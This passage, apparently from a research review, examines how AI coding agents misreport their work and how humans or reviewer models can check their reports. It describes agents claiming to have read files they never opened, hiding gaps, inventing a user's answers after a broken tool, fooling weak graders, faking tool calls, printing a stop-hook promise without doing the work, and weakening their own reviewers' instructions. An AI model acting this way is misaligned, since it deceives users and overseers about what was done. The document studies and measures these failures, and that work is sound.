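None of the differences in tasks solved was statistically significant, but the data can't rule out a loss of about six percentage points for Kimi. The agents could still run the project's own tests and try out pieces of code, so the study casts doubt on the value of writing new test files but is much weaker evidence about the value of running the code. In the new test files, the agents wrote more statements that print a value for them to look at than statements that check whether a value is right.

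### Rewarding an admission of failure

Developers can also train agents to report failures honestly. In its 2025 documentation for GPT-5, OpenAI describes giving the model tasks it couldn't complete and rewarding it for saying so. Some coding tasks needed a network connection or hardware that wasn't available, and others were far too large. In other exercises, OpenAI disabled a tool the model needed or left out part of the request, such as an image the user asked about.

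In Bottman and Oblomkov's terms, an honest attempt at an impossible task never earns a reward, so a grader that can be fooled trains the model to bluff. If admitting that it could not do the task also earns a reward, the model has a better option than bluffing.

On OpenAI's test of deception in coding tasks, GPT-5's reasoning version gave deceptive answers 17% of the time, compared with 47% for o3. GPT-5 did better on 10 of the 11 kinds of obstacle. The two models differ in many other ways, so this training may not account for the whole improvement. OpenAI's monitor still flagged some deceptive answers in a sample of conversations meant to represent ordinary use.

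The lesson may not carry over to other kinds of impossible task. GPT-5 cheated on most of the altered SWE-bench tasks in ImpossibleBench, although it could have reported the faulty tests. The method also works only if the trainer knows that a task is impossible, because rewarding every admission of failure on ordinary tasks would teach an agent to give up.

### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a second approach, which scores honesty separately from success. The model answers as usual, then receives a request for a "confession", in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, says whether it followed each one, and mentions any doubts or difficult judgements. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. This score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that admits to cheating keeps any reward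 it got by cheating.

The grader of the confession can make mistakes too, so the model might learn to fool it as well. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that telling the truth is usually easier. In their example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the task's grader, so training favours the trick. If the model denies the trick in its confession, it might again succeed half the time. But it can also point to the line of code that cheats, which is easy to verify. If that convinces the confession's grader more than half the time, training favours an honest confession.

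OpenAI tested this idea with a writing task in which each sentence had to have a certain number of words. The judge was a weak model that was bad at counting. The model being trained learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have 12 words. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate during training, until the model admitted almost every failure.

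Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess 4.4% of the time. This seems to be a share of all runs, so the model must have failed to confess a higher share of its violations. If it broke an instruction in 20 runs out of 100, it would have failed to confess about 22% of its violations.

According to OpenAI, almost all the missing confessions came from genuine confusion, such as an ambiguous instruction or a mistake that the model hadn't noticed. In code review, a confession might well reveal that an agent deleted a test, but it probably wouldn't reveal that the agent had misread the discount rule, because the agent would sincerely report that it had followed it. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer questions honestly but not mention problems that nobody thought to ask about. OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept and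 hasn't yet trained it at a large scale.

### Asking the agent whether it finished

Users can get some of the same benefit without any special training. It is worth taking a few seconds to ask the agent, "did you complete the full instructions?" When Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, asked Claude this, it readily admitted that it had not, which suggests that its first reports were misleading in ways it could have avoided.

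Asking an agent a general question about problems can also reveal flaws. One agent built a set of questions for a user but accidentally included part of the answer in each question. When the user asked to see some of the data, the agent showed him a neatly formatted sample and didn't mention the flaw. When he asked whether it had noticed any issues, it immediately pointed out the flaw.

He had less success when he tried to make this automatic. When he gave the agent a checklist to complete before it could stop, it skipped steps or invented excuses such as time constraints. He then added a stop hook that let the agent finish only after it had printed a sentence promising that it had completed the task and the checklist. Sometimes it printed the sentence without having done the work. Spotify's hook is harder to evade because it runs the tests itself, whereas his only checked for the sentence.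 But he was mostly worried about large, loosely defined tasks, where no command can establish that the work is complete. Even on those tasks, a very thorough checklist made the results worse with Opus 4.6, because the agent spent too long on unproductive steps.

A direct question can also produce a false admission. *Are You Sure?* (2023) found that challenging a model's answers lowered its performance. Newer models may be less easily swayed, but it is still safer to ask a neutral question, such as "Which parts of the request have you not finished or tested?", and to check the reply against the code.

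Greenblatt's experience seems to conflict with Wang and Zhang's result, in which a direct question didn't help, probably because they asked about different things. When asked, an agent can easily identify that it never converted half the program. But if it has concluded that overwriting a field counts as preserving it, it will find no error to report.

Supporters can reply that self-checking is worth doing even if it removes only some faults, since it takes little effort and leaves fewer for others to find. That is a good argument for doing it first, but a weaker one for letting the agent's own checks decide whether to accept the work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that OpenAI itself advises people who use GPT-5.6 as a coding agent to supervise its work, especially on long tasks.

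## How often agents misreport their work, and how a report can be checked

If developers could trust an agent's report of what it had finished and tested, they would only need to look closely at the rest. How far this works depends on how often reports are wrong and whether someone can find the wrong ones without redoing the work. Measured error rates from 2026 range from under 2% to over 80%, largely because the researchers counted different things.

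### Reviews of files the agent never opened

The highest figure comes from OverclaimBench, the test Smyth and colleagues used to show that agents claim to have read files they never opened. They gave agents five review jobs, each ending in a one-page brief. Three involved code: a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of a company's cloud set-up (100 files) and a decision on whether a payments service was ready for release (221 files). The other two involved vetting 240 mathematical proofs and turning 519 files from a software team's backlog into a plan. Each job contained one to four planted faults, such as code that stored customers' full card numbers. In the prompts, the researchers put no pressure on the agents to deceive and asked them to report how they had scoped the review.

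The researchers ran twelve models 20 times on each job. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code jobs, which left 1,140 runs. A program searched each transcript to see which files the agent had opened. The standard was lenient, because a file counted as "touched" if the agent had received even one line that appeared in no other file, including as a search result. Agents still left at least one file untouched in 774 runs, or 67.9%.

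For each of those runs, an AI judge compared the agent's final message and saved brief with the list of files it had touched. In 52.8% of the incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed a complete one. In another 27.5%, it didn't mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading. Together they make up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, or about 55% of all 1,140 runs. The judge seems fairly reliable on this point, since it gave the same answer every time for 91% of the runs when the researchers had it repeat each verdict eight times.

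In one extreme case, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read them all in full. Other reports misled without containing a false statement. GPT-5.6 Terra truthfully reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but it had opened only 136 of them. Claude Opus 5 gave an honest report in one run, listing how many proofs it had read from each folder and calling the 113 unread ones in the largest folder "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

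When a review was incomplete, Opus 5's reports were misleading least often (59%) and GPT-5.6 Luna's most often (96%). Grok 4.6 rarely claimed to have done a full review when it hadn't (10%), but it often failed to mention that the review was incomplete (66%), so counting only false statements would have made it look much more honest than it was.

The planted faults show what a reader of these reports might miss.

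| What the agent did | Planted faults missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Left files out and didn't mention it | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Left files out and claimed a full review | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |
| Left files out and admitted it | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |

Agents that admitted to a partial review missed the most faults, so an honest report is no sign of a thorough review, though its reader knows to look further. The comparison is a little unfair to these agents, because admissions were most common on the proofs, where the faults were hard to spot. Most misses happened because some or all of the relevant lines had not appeared in the agent's output. Agents reported 1.8% of the faults in those cases, and 83.2% when all the relevant lines had appeared.

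Smyth and colleagues warn against applying these rates to all agent work. They made the jobs long and scattered the evidence across many files, partly because simpler jobs did not reliably produce the behaviour. The 80.4% is therefore best read as a rate for long, tedious reviews. They also designed the jobs mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

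### Handing the reading to other agents

Many coding agents can pass parts of a job to subagents, which are separate runs that report back to the main one. Smyth and colleagues tested whether this helps in another 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models. They told the agent to give subagents a substantial part of the work in half the runs and to do everything itself in the other half.

Agents reported 69.6% of the planted faults with subagents and 49.9% without. With subagents, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, and the number of misleading reports fell from about 276 to about 183. But the share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. A developer is therefore less likely to get a misleading report from an agent that delegates, but that agent is also less likely to disclose a gap when its review has one.

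The main agent may not know exactly what its subagents read. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 (the safety document published with the model) says that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

The results for GPT-5.6 are also discouraging, because OpenAI released it after starting to reward models for admitting that a task was impossible. In the main experiment, the three GPT-5.6 models claimed a full review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs, and 93.6% of their reports on those runs were misleading. Nobody tested the same models without this training, so it may still have had an effect. But learning to admit that a task is impossible may not teach a model to admit that it stopped early on a task it could have finished.

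### Reports from ordinary work

Yang and colleagues examined 435 reports, each from a different session in SWE-chat, the public collection of real coding sessions. One researcher compared each report with the transcript up to that point, and a second checked the result. They found that 162 reports (37.24%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not fully support, and 100 of these contained more than one such claim.

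They also sorted 339 claims into four categories. In each case, a user had challenged the claim and the agent had then admitted it was inaccurate or unsupported. The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims fit more than one category.

| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported "All changes are in place", but part of the page still used the old text boxes |
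| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported "All clean" after looking at only part of a checking tool's output |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio function for a silent recording without a test that isolated it |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported a fix as "deployed and healthy" on the basis of a health check on an older version |

In one case of overstated success, the agent reported "Done" after pushing to the wrong branch. The user noticed because the pull request's page still showed conflicts. In another case, the agent pushed a fix for a live service and reported it "deployed and healthy". The health check had passed, but the old version was still running and the new one hadn't started.

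In both cases the agent had done real work and could point to a real success (225 passing tests in one, a healthy service in the other). But that success was evidence for something other than what the agent claimed, so a reader who checked only for invented evidence would have missed the problem.

Correcting such a claim took a median of three further user turns and about six minutes of recorded agent time. The averages were higher, at 4.3 turns and 12.7 minutes, because a few cases took much longer. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions, though some of that may have been about the broken software rather than the report. The 339 claims include only errors that a user noticed and the agent conceded, so the mix of categories may differ in reports that nobody questioned.

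Tang and colleagues counted only problems that users raised. They used GPT-5.4 to search their 20,574 sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A second pass removed almost half of these episodes as poorly supported, leaving 16,118. The agent had misreported its own work in 22.58% of them.

This is a share of complaints, not of reports or sessions. It comes to roughly 3,640 episodes, which would cover less than 18% of the sessions even if each had happened in a different one. But the count leaves out every false report that a user believed.

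Misreporting also made up a growing share of complaints between February 2025 and April 2026, but it may not have become more frequent, because complaints of all kinds became rarer relative to the number of user turns. The increase in share was also not statistically significant within command-line sessions or code-editor sessions taken separately. Command-line sessions became more common over the period, which could explain part of the trend, since misreporting accounts for 26.7% of complaints in those sessions and 20.4% in code-editor sessions.

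Zhang describes a fourth measurement, by the research group Transluce. An AI judge read whole sessions and looked for "overselling". An agent oversells when its messages alone would make a reasonable user think the work was materially better, more complete or better verified than the transcript supports, even though an accurate account was easily available. The judge found overselling in 34.7% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and 5.7% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own work.

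Most cases were fairly mild. For example, an agent might list a new menu link under "Verified working" even though the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it. The judge rated a case as severe if the conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious, for instance if untested code went live. A second model then argued against each severe rating. Severe overselling appeared in 1.8% of the public sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's own.

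In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a planned product. The question tool was broken and returned 16 blank answers. The agent invented a choice for each question, saved the choices as the user's decisions and presented a summary of them. The user then asked where the answers had come from.

### Agents hired to build agents

Some users ask a coding agent to build another AI agent, for example one that translates scientific papers. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, tested this with 25 tasks and compared the coding agents' final reports with the records of their work. Six of 42 reports on agents built from scratch conflicted with the records, as did 3 of 19 reports on existing agents that the coding agent had to improve. The coding agents claimed completion in all nine, and none of the reports in which they admitted partial failure conflicted with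 the records, so if a reader has little time, it probably makes sense to check claims of complete success first.

The agents that the coding agent delivered could misreport their work too. In another set of tasks, the coding agent had to add features to an existing agent. In 13 of the 33 runs that delivered something, the resulting agent reported outcomes that its own logs or saved data contradicted. One agent that was supposed to document the effects of code changes left four of its five required kinds of output empty in every hidden test, but declared its work complete.

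Developers now look for misreporting themselves. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in the system cards for its Claude 5 models, and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic. Developers' figures need to be interpreted as carefully as any others. GPT-5's 17% rate of deceptive answers, for example, came from tasks with deliberate obstacles, so it does not estimate the rate in everyday use.

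### Why the rates differ

| Study | What the rate is a share of | Source of the work | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Incomplete reviews | Five long review jobs | 80.4% |
| Yang and colleagues | Reports | Public sessions | 37.2% |
| Zhang | Sessions | Public sessions | 34.7% (1.8% severe) |
| Tang and colleagues | Episodes of user pushback | Public sessions | 22.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | Final reports | Commissioned agents, built or improved | 14.8% |
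| Zhang | Sessions | Transluce's own sessions | 5.7% (0.1% severe) |

The choice of unit can greatly change the measured rate of misreporting. If an agent writes three reports in each of ten sessions, and each report contains six claims, it makes 180 claims in all. If nine of those claims are false, and they fall in six reports from four sessions, the agent has misreported its work in 5% of claims, 20% of reports and 40% of sessions. If users object eight times and two of those objections concern a false claim, misreporting accounts for 25% of objections. If none of the false claims does any damage, the rate would be 0% in a study that counted only serious consequences.

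The rate also depends on what counts as a bad claim. Using SWE-chat data, Yang and colleagues found a bad claim in 37.2% of reports, and Transluce found at least one in 34.7% of sessions. A session usually contains several reports, so under the same standard the rate for sessions should be considerably higher than the rate for reports. Transluce's rate is probably lower because its judge ignored slips that wouldn't affect a reasonable user's next step, whereas Yang and colleagues also counted small errors, such as the wrong number of to-do files.

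Agents seem to misreport their work more often on harder tasks. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, suspects this from his own use, and OverclaimBench needed long jobs to produce misreporting reliably. Transluce's two figures differ by a factor of six even though the same judge used the same rubric, so the users, tasks and models must matter a great deal, but we can't tell from these figures which matters most.

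Averaging the rates would not give a meaningful figure, because they are shares of different things. The studies are also not fully independent. Yang and colleagues, Zhang, and Tang and colleagues all took some or all of their sessions from SWE-chat, the dataset from Baumann and colleagues. Yang and colleagues also found their 339 claims by starting from cases that Tang and colleagues had identified.

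A team would learn more from its own agent's reports. If it checks 50 at random and finds a bad claim in 10, the true rate is probably between about 10% and 34%. This range is wide, but it applies to the team's own agent and tasks.

### Checking a report claim by claim

The researchers' methods for judging reports also work as a procedure for a developer or a reviewer agent:

1. Pick out each claim that someone could check, such as "all tests pass". Leave out plans and clearly labelled guesses.
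2. Find the record that should support it, such as a command's output, the changed lines or a deployment log.
3. Check that the record is about the same object, the same version and the same conditions as the claim.
4. Mark the claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported.

Suppose an agent has repaired the shop's discount, and its report makes four claims.

| Claim | What the records show | Mark |
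|---|---|---|
| "Two £25 items now cost £45" | The final version of the checkout charged £45 for that basket | Supported |
| "All 212 tests pass" | All 212 passed, but the agent edited the checkout afterwards | Unsupported (older version) |
| "The discount works in the mobile app" | The agent tested only the website | Unsupported (different object) |
| "The fix is live" | The deployment log shows the previous version still running | Contradicted |

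An unsupported claim may still be true. The 212 tests might well pass on the final version, and rerunning them would show whether they do. A contradicted claim is more serious, because the agent had the correct information, or could easily have got it, and reported something else. Such a claim is a reason to check the rest of the report more closely.

The checker also has to decide how much evidence to demand. Transluce's rubric counts "tests pass" as unsupported if the transcript contains no test run, which seems right, but asking for separate proof of every routine step would be excessive. In one session, an agent reported that an installation command had created a file, but never looked for the file afterwards. Yang and colleagues accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file, the command had succeeded, and the file had not existed before.

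A caveat in an agent's report should count as disclosure only if it specifies what the agent did not do or check. If the agent skipped the tests and wrote "Let me know if you hit any issues", the user would not learn from this that the tests were skipped. A caveat such as "I couldn't open the page in a browser" is specific enough for the user to know what remains to be checked.

Even a genuine record can mislead if the agent has trimmed it. In the "All clean" case, the agent had filtered a code-checking tool's output down to one line: "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." This line shows that the tool ran, but the tool can also print it alongside error messages, which the filter would have removed. A later check did find an error. A reviewer should therefore look at the full output.

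Omissions are harder to catch because no sentence in the report is false. Zhang notes that a judge has to go through the entire transcript to find them. Besides checking the report's claims, it helps to list everything the user asked for and check whether the report covers it. A developer who asked for a review of 221 files would then look for a statement about all 221, and would notice that "enumerated and compiled" does not mean "read".

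The checker also has to trust the record. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls, which make it look as if the agent ran commands it did not run. Such faking is presumably rare in ordinary work, but it is a good reason to record logs with software the agent cannot edit and to rerun important commands instead of relying on their saved output.

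Checking every claim this carefully would take a long time, so Yang and colleagues recommend concentrating on the claims a team uses to decide what to accept, merge or deploy. It is more urgent to catch a false claim that a security fix is live than a wrong count of to-do files.

Agents that attach output to their claims could make checking easier by also naming the version and conditions the output covers and listing what they have not checked. But an agent that learns only to avoid false claims may hedge everything or leave out work it did. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest testing graders on three reports of the same work: one overstated, one accurate and one that hedges too much. The grader should give all three the same score for the work and give the accurate one the best score for honesty.

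### Letting an AI do the checking

Yang and colleagues automated much of this procedure in FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra. Given a report and the transcript that led up to it, FaithDetector picks out the claims, looks for the four kinds of problem they had identified, and returns a verdict on each claim with the evidence and a reason. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and asked only, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?"

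They scored both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 reports. Going by the published rates, about 484 of these claims, or one in five, were bad. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the same rates.

| Method | Recall | Precision | Bad claims found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 87% | 91% | 421 | 42 |
| Plain request | 60% | 79% | 289 | 78 |

About 3% of the claims that FaithDetector did not flag were bad, compared with 21% before the check. The check needs no human effort, but a team would still want to verify the few claims on which a release depends.

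In one report, the agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more items when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector flagged the difference, while the plain request found no clear problem in that part of the report. Among its false alarms, FaithDetector flagged the file from the installation command because it required separate confirmation that the file existed.

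These results may somewhat overstate how well the detector works. The same researchers defined the categories, labelled the claims and built the detector, so the labels and the detector could share mistakes. All the reports came from public projects, and the researchers have not tested the method inside companies. The comparison also doesn't show whether the four categories improved the results or whether any step-by-step procedure would have done as well. The detector might become less reliable if a developer used it as a training reward, since agents could learn to write claims that it misses.

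LEDGER (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) is a related method that builds a graph linking an agent's claims to evidence in its transcript. A graph is useful when claims depend on each other. For example, "ready to merge" might depend on "all tests pass", which depends on a particular test run. If the agent edits the code after that run, a reader can follow the links and see that the run no longer supports either claim.

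### Accurate reports of wrong code

A report can pass all these checks and still describe code that doesn't work. In *AgentSWE*, coding agents built new agents from scratch. The new agents averaged 11.2 out of 100 on hidden cases, yet only 6 of the 42 final reports contradicted the records. In 11 of the runs, the new agent scored at least 90 on the examples that the coding agent could see. Reporting that score would have been accurate, but these 11 agents averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases.

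A transcript also can't show how carefully an agent read something. On OverclaimBench, agents failed to report about 17% of the planted faults even when every relevant line had appeared in their output. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof to approve. In the runs where the model approved it, it restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change, and reported that it had checked the argument line by line. The transcript would confirm that the model had opened the file, but not that it had checked the proof as written.

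Checking a report can therefore replace only part of an inspection. If the records show that the full set of tests passed on the final version of the shop's checkout, a reviewer has little reason to rerun them and can check the unsupported claims instead. But someone still has to find out whether the tests expect the right prices and whether delivery charges count towards the £40.

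## Whether the checker misses what the writer missed

Teams that use several checks hope that each one will catch what the others miss. Suppose the tests, an AI reviewer and a human reviewer each miss 30% of faults. If their failures are independent, meaning a miss by one doesn't make a miss by another more likely, only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of faults get past all three. If they all miss the same faults, 30% still get through, so the second and third checks add nothing.

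Most real combinations of checks probably miss some of the same faults, but not all of them. Suppose each of three checks misses 30% of faults. One fault in ten is invisible to all three, perhaps because the request never mentioned the case, and the checks fail independently on the rest. Each check then misses about 22% of the other faults, and about 11% of all faults get past all three (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.22³).

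| How the three checks fail | Faults missed by all three, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Independently | 27 |
| Together on one fault in ten, otherwise independently | about 110 |
| Always on the same faults | 300 |

In the middle case, a fourth check with the same weakness could not bring the total below 100.

### Estimating the overlap from known faults

A team can measure the overlap in what two checks miss by running them separately on the same known faults and counting how many both miss. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, did this with 150 faults planted in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, including code, tutorials and scripts for talks. A fresh session of Claude and a session of GPT-5.4 each reviewed the work.

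| | GPT-5.4 found it | GPT-5.4 missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude found it | 35 | 21 |
| Claude missed it | 29 | 65 |

Of the 150 faults, Claude missed 94 and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their failures were independent, they would have missed about 94 × 86 / 150 = 54 of the same faults, but they missed 65 of the same ones. GPT-5.4 missed 57% of all the faults but 69% of those Claude had missed. The 69% is the relevant figure for a team that already uses Claude and is thinking of adding GPT-5.4.

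When the total number of faults is unknown, it can be estimated from the overlap between two reviewers' findings, but the estimate will be too low if the reviewers tend to miss the same faults. GPT-5.4 found 35 of the 56 faults that Claude found, or 62.5%. If it found the same share of all faults, its 64 findings would imply a total of about 102. The two reviewers together found 85, which would leave about 17, but 65 actually remained.

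A set of known faults should include some that users reported later, because a set made up only of faults that reviewers caught leaves out everything they all missed. Planted faults may be too easy. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) tested five models on 100 small planted bugs and 50 real pull requests. The best model's combined score for precision and recall was 0.847 on the planted bugs and 0.066 on the real changes. The researchers labelled the real bugs automatically from the lines that developers had changed, so bad labels may explain part of the drop. In 19 of the 150 cases, none of the models found anything.

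### Does a different model help?

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a writer and a reviewer from the same model family share their design, training data and reward, so together they may miss nearly as much as either would alone. The usual remedy is to use another company's model as the reviewer.

That may help less than people expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The average correlation between two models' errors, *φ*, was 0.391. For *k* judges, the number of independent votes they are worth is roughly

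*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*),

which gives 2.2 for these nine. However many similar judges someone adds, the number can't exceed 1/*φ*, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. By the same measure, human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, depending on the dataset.

These were older models, and the items were not code. Kohli also studied majority votes, in which weak judges can outvote a good one. In code review, one correct objection can be enough to expose a fault, so a second reviewer can't undo what the first one found, though it may raise false alarms.

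In Song's experiment, one Claude review plus one GPT-5.4 review found 56.7% of the planted faults, compared with 42.7% for two Claude reviews. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. The study was small and had one author, who matched findings to faults automatically, and the 56.7% came from the best of the repeated runs. Only ten of the 30 pieces were code, and Claude did better than GPT-5.4 on those.

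Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, made a similar comparison using only code. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote short Python functions, and Dong kept 110 faulty ones that had passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. These faults had already got past one check, so they are harder to catch than average. A second check usually has to catch faults that a first one missed, so its miss rate on all faults is a poor guide to how much it will add.

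GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 10.7% of these faulty functions in one reading. Across eight readings, it flagged 30.0% of them and 16.0% of the correct functions. If the readings had failed independently, eight should have caught about 60% of the faulty functions.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same company as the writer, blocked 4 of the 110 faulty functions in eight readings, compared with 33 for GPT-5.6 Terra. Sonnet also blocked fewer correct functions (3.3%). When Dong counted every problem the models reported, including those they graded as minor, Sonnet flagged more functions than GPT-5.6 Terra, both faulty (59.1% against 34.5%) and correct (34.0% against 19.3%). Much of the apparent difference therefore came from how serious a problem had to be before the reviewer blocked the change, which makes it weak evidence that Sonnet was lenient towards code from a related model. The two models also ran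 with different randomness settings, which affects how much repeated readings can add.

Three model families, with 20 readings between them, flagged nothing in 57 of the 110 faulty functions. Two AI raters later judged that in 44 of those, the written description didn't determine what the hidden tests required. Six families, with 40 readings between them, still flagged nothing in 32 functions. If the raters are right, many of the shared misses came from the specification rather than from the models' training, and fixing them would require someone to ask what the function was supposed to do, not a reviewer from another company.

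### Checks of different kinds

Dong also compared how well an AI reviewer and an ordinary program found faults, such as mixed units or duplicated rows, in 140 scientific data tables. The program applied rules taken from the tables' documentation and flagged 92 tables, while the AI reviewer flagged 65. Both missed the same 28 tables. Independent checks with the same miss rates would both have missed about 26, so their misses were close to independent, much closer than those of Song's two language models.

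The AI reviewer and the program succeeded for different reasons. The AI reviewer found none of the duplicated rows, which a program can detect by comparing every row. But it noticed that atoms whose radii varied by 135 picometres could not have an average radius of 1.6 picometres, which no rule in the program covered. Dong chose the mix of faults, and a different mix could give more or less overlap between the faults each one finds.

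People and AI reviewers seem to share some blind spots. By the CRBugBench figures, human reviewers and Claude Opus 5 missed about 179 of the same bugs out of 1,000. If their misses were independent, they would have about 140 in common. Some bugs are harder for everyone to find, which probably explains part of the overlap in all these comparisons.

A reviewer may miss a writer's mistake because the two models had similar training or because the mistake is hard to find. To tell which, researchers would need to have several reviewers each check the natural mistakes of several writers, all at the same false alarm rate. If Claude reviewers did relatively worse on Claude's mistakes and GPT reviewers did relatively worse on GPT's, teams would have good reason to use writers and reviewers from different companies. If all the reviewers missed the same mistakes, teams would do better to add a different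 kind of check or improve the specification.

### A fresh session for the same model

An agent that reviews its own work in the same conversation not only has the same knowledge as the writer but also tends to rate the work too favorably. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to write patches for SWE-bench issues and rate their correctness. They measured how often a patch that passed the tests got a better rating than one that failed. This happened 99% of the time when the patch appeared in a new conversation as if the user had supplied it. The rate fell to 92% when the model rated the patch in its next turn, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in a single response. The ratings of wrong patches rose the most.

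The effect appeared to some extent in all ten models studied, though not in every task. In one setting, models became five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed malicious instructions planted in the code. Giving a model more room to reason did not reliably help. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the patch made little difference, so the effect seems to come from the conversation itself rather than from the model knowing it wrote the patch.

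A team can easily address this by copying the change into a new session before asking for a review. Testing a reviewer on somebody else's code can miss the problem, because the format of the conversation made almost no difference to accuracy when the models rated code from another source. Khullar and colleagues used short exchanges, and the effect could be larger or smaller after hours of work.

But a fresh session doesn't give the model new abilities. Song found that a fresh session of Claude scored only slightly better than the session that had written the work, and the difference could be due to chance. The two kinds of session also found largely the same faults, overlapping about as much as two fresh sessions did with each other.

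Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reports that its reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each pull request Devin writes, and that about 58% of them are severe. According to a summary by the software company ZenML, Cognition gives the reviewer none of the writer's context, partly so that it looks more deeply into areas the writer did not fully explore. Cognition's figures show that a second run by a similar system is useful, but not how many faults both runs missed.

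Some apparent favouritism towards a model's own code is a preference for its style. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time. But Gemini and DeepSeek also chose Claude's solution about 64% of the time, and Claude's preference largely disappeared once the researchers made the code's surface style uniform. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) adds that a model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Neither objection applies to the result from Khullar and colleagues, because they compared ratings of the same code.

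### Showing or hiding the writer's explanation

An explanation can help a reviewer find a fault or persuade it that there is none. Luo and colleagues found that reviewers made more of the expected points when they could read the coding agent's messages. But *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) reports that carefully worded pull request descriptions led AI reviewers to miss known vulnerabilities. When the descriptions were removed, the reviewers caught all the relevant vulnerabilities they had missed.

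These results are compatible, because an honest explanation shows the reviewer where the difficult parts are, while a misleading one draws attention away from them. As with human reviewers, it seems sensible to have the AI reviewer record its findings before it reads the explanation. It should then withdraw a finding only if evidence from the code or a test justifies doing so. The reviewer needs to see the request throughout, because otherwise it can only compare the code with itself.

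There is little direct evidence on whether hiding the writer's explanation helps a checker find faults. Dong tried to test the effect of hiding a claimed result from an AI reviewer of research reports. The reviewer found six problems that six earlier rounds had missed. But its instructions pointed it to two files that contained the hidden result, and a seventh ordinary round might also have found something new. A proper test would give reviewers the same correct and faulty code changes, each randomly assigned an honest explanation, an oversold one or none. Hiding explanations by default would make sense if, at the rate agents actually oversell, oversold explanations caused reviewers to miss more faults than honest ones helped them find.

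### When the writer commissions the review

Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, often has a separate copy of a model review an agent's work. He finds that this gives a reasonable picture of the work in fairly straightforward cases if he tells the reviewer not to trust existing descriptions, but he has run into several recurring problems. This is one researcher's experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in early 2026, and mostly on unusually hard tasks.

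When an agent launches its own reviewer, it sometimes writes instructions that lead to a less serious or less critical review. Greenblatt tentatively attributes this to a general habit of downplaying problems. The user can avoid such instructions by writing the review instructions in advance and having software start the review.

An agent's write-up also sometimes convinces reviewers that the agent achieved something it had not. This occasionally happened even when he had told the reviewer to look for the exact kind of cheating the agent had done. If a reviewer objects that part of the task is missing, the agent may call the gap a documented limitation or leave it for future work, and reviewers often accept this. Agents respond much better when a human user even hints that something still needs doing.

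This makes reviewers' scores risky for choosing between several attempts at a task. Greenblatt found that the scores could correlate surprisingly poorly with real progress, partly because attempts in which the agent cheated and overstated its results achieved less but looked better. A team that keeps the highest-scoring attempt may therefore favor attempts that overstate their results.

Reviewers were much more likely to catch cheating when he told them to look for it and described the kind to expect. Dong's more controlled experiments offer some support. Adding a sentence to the reviewer's rules that told it to find what the visible tests did not cover raised the number of faulty functions it flagged from 10 to 25 out of 56. Objections to correct functions also rose by 12.5 percentage points, though that increase could be due to chance. It is also unclear whether the extra objections led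 to better code after revision.

A team could test Greenblatt's observations by reviewing the same finished work twice, once with instructions from the agent that did the work and once with fixed instructions from a person. If some of the work contained known shortcuts, the difference in how many each review caught would show how much the agent's instructions weakened the review. The test should also include sound work, since a reviewer told to expect cheating may report it where there is none.

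### Is checking easier than writing?

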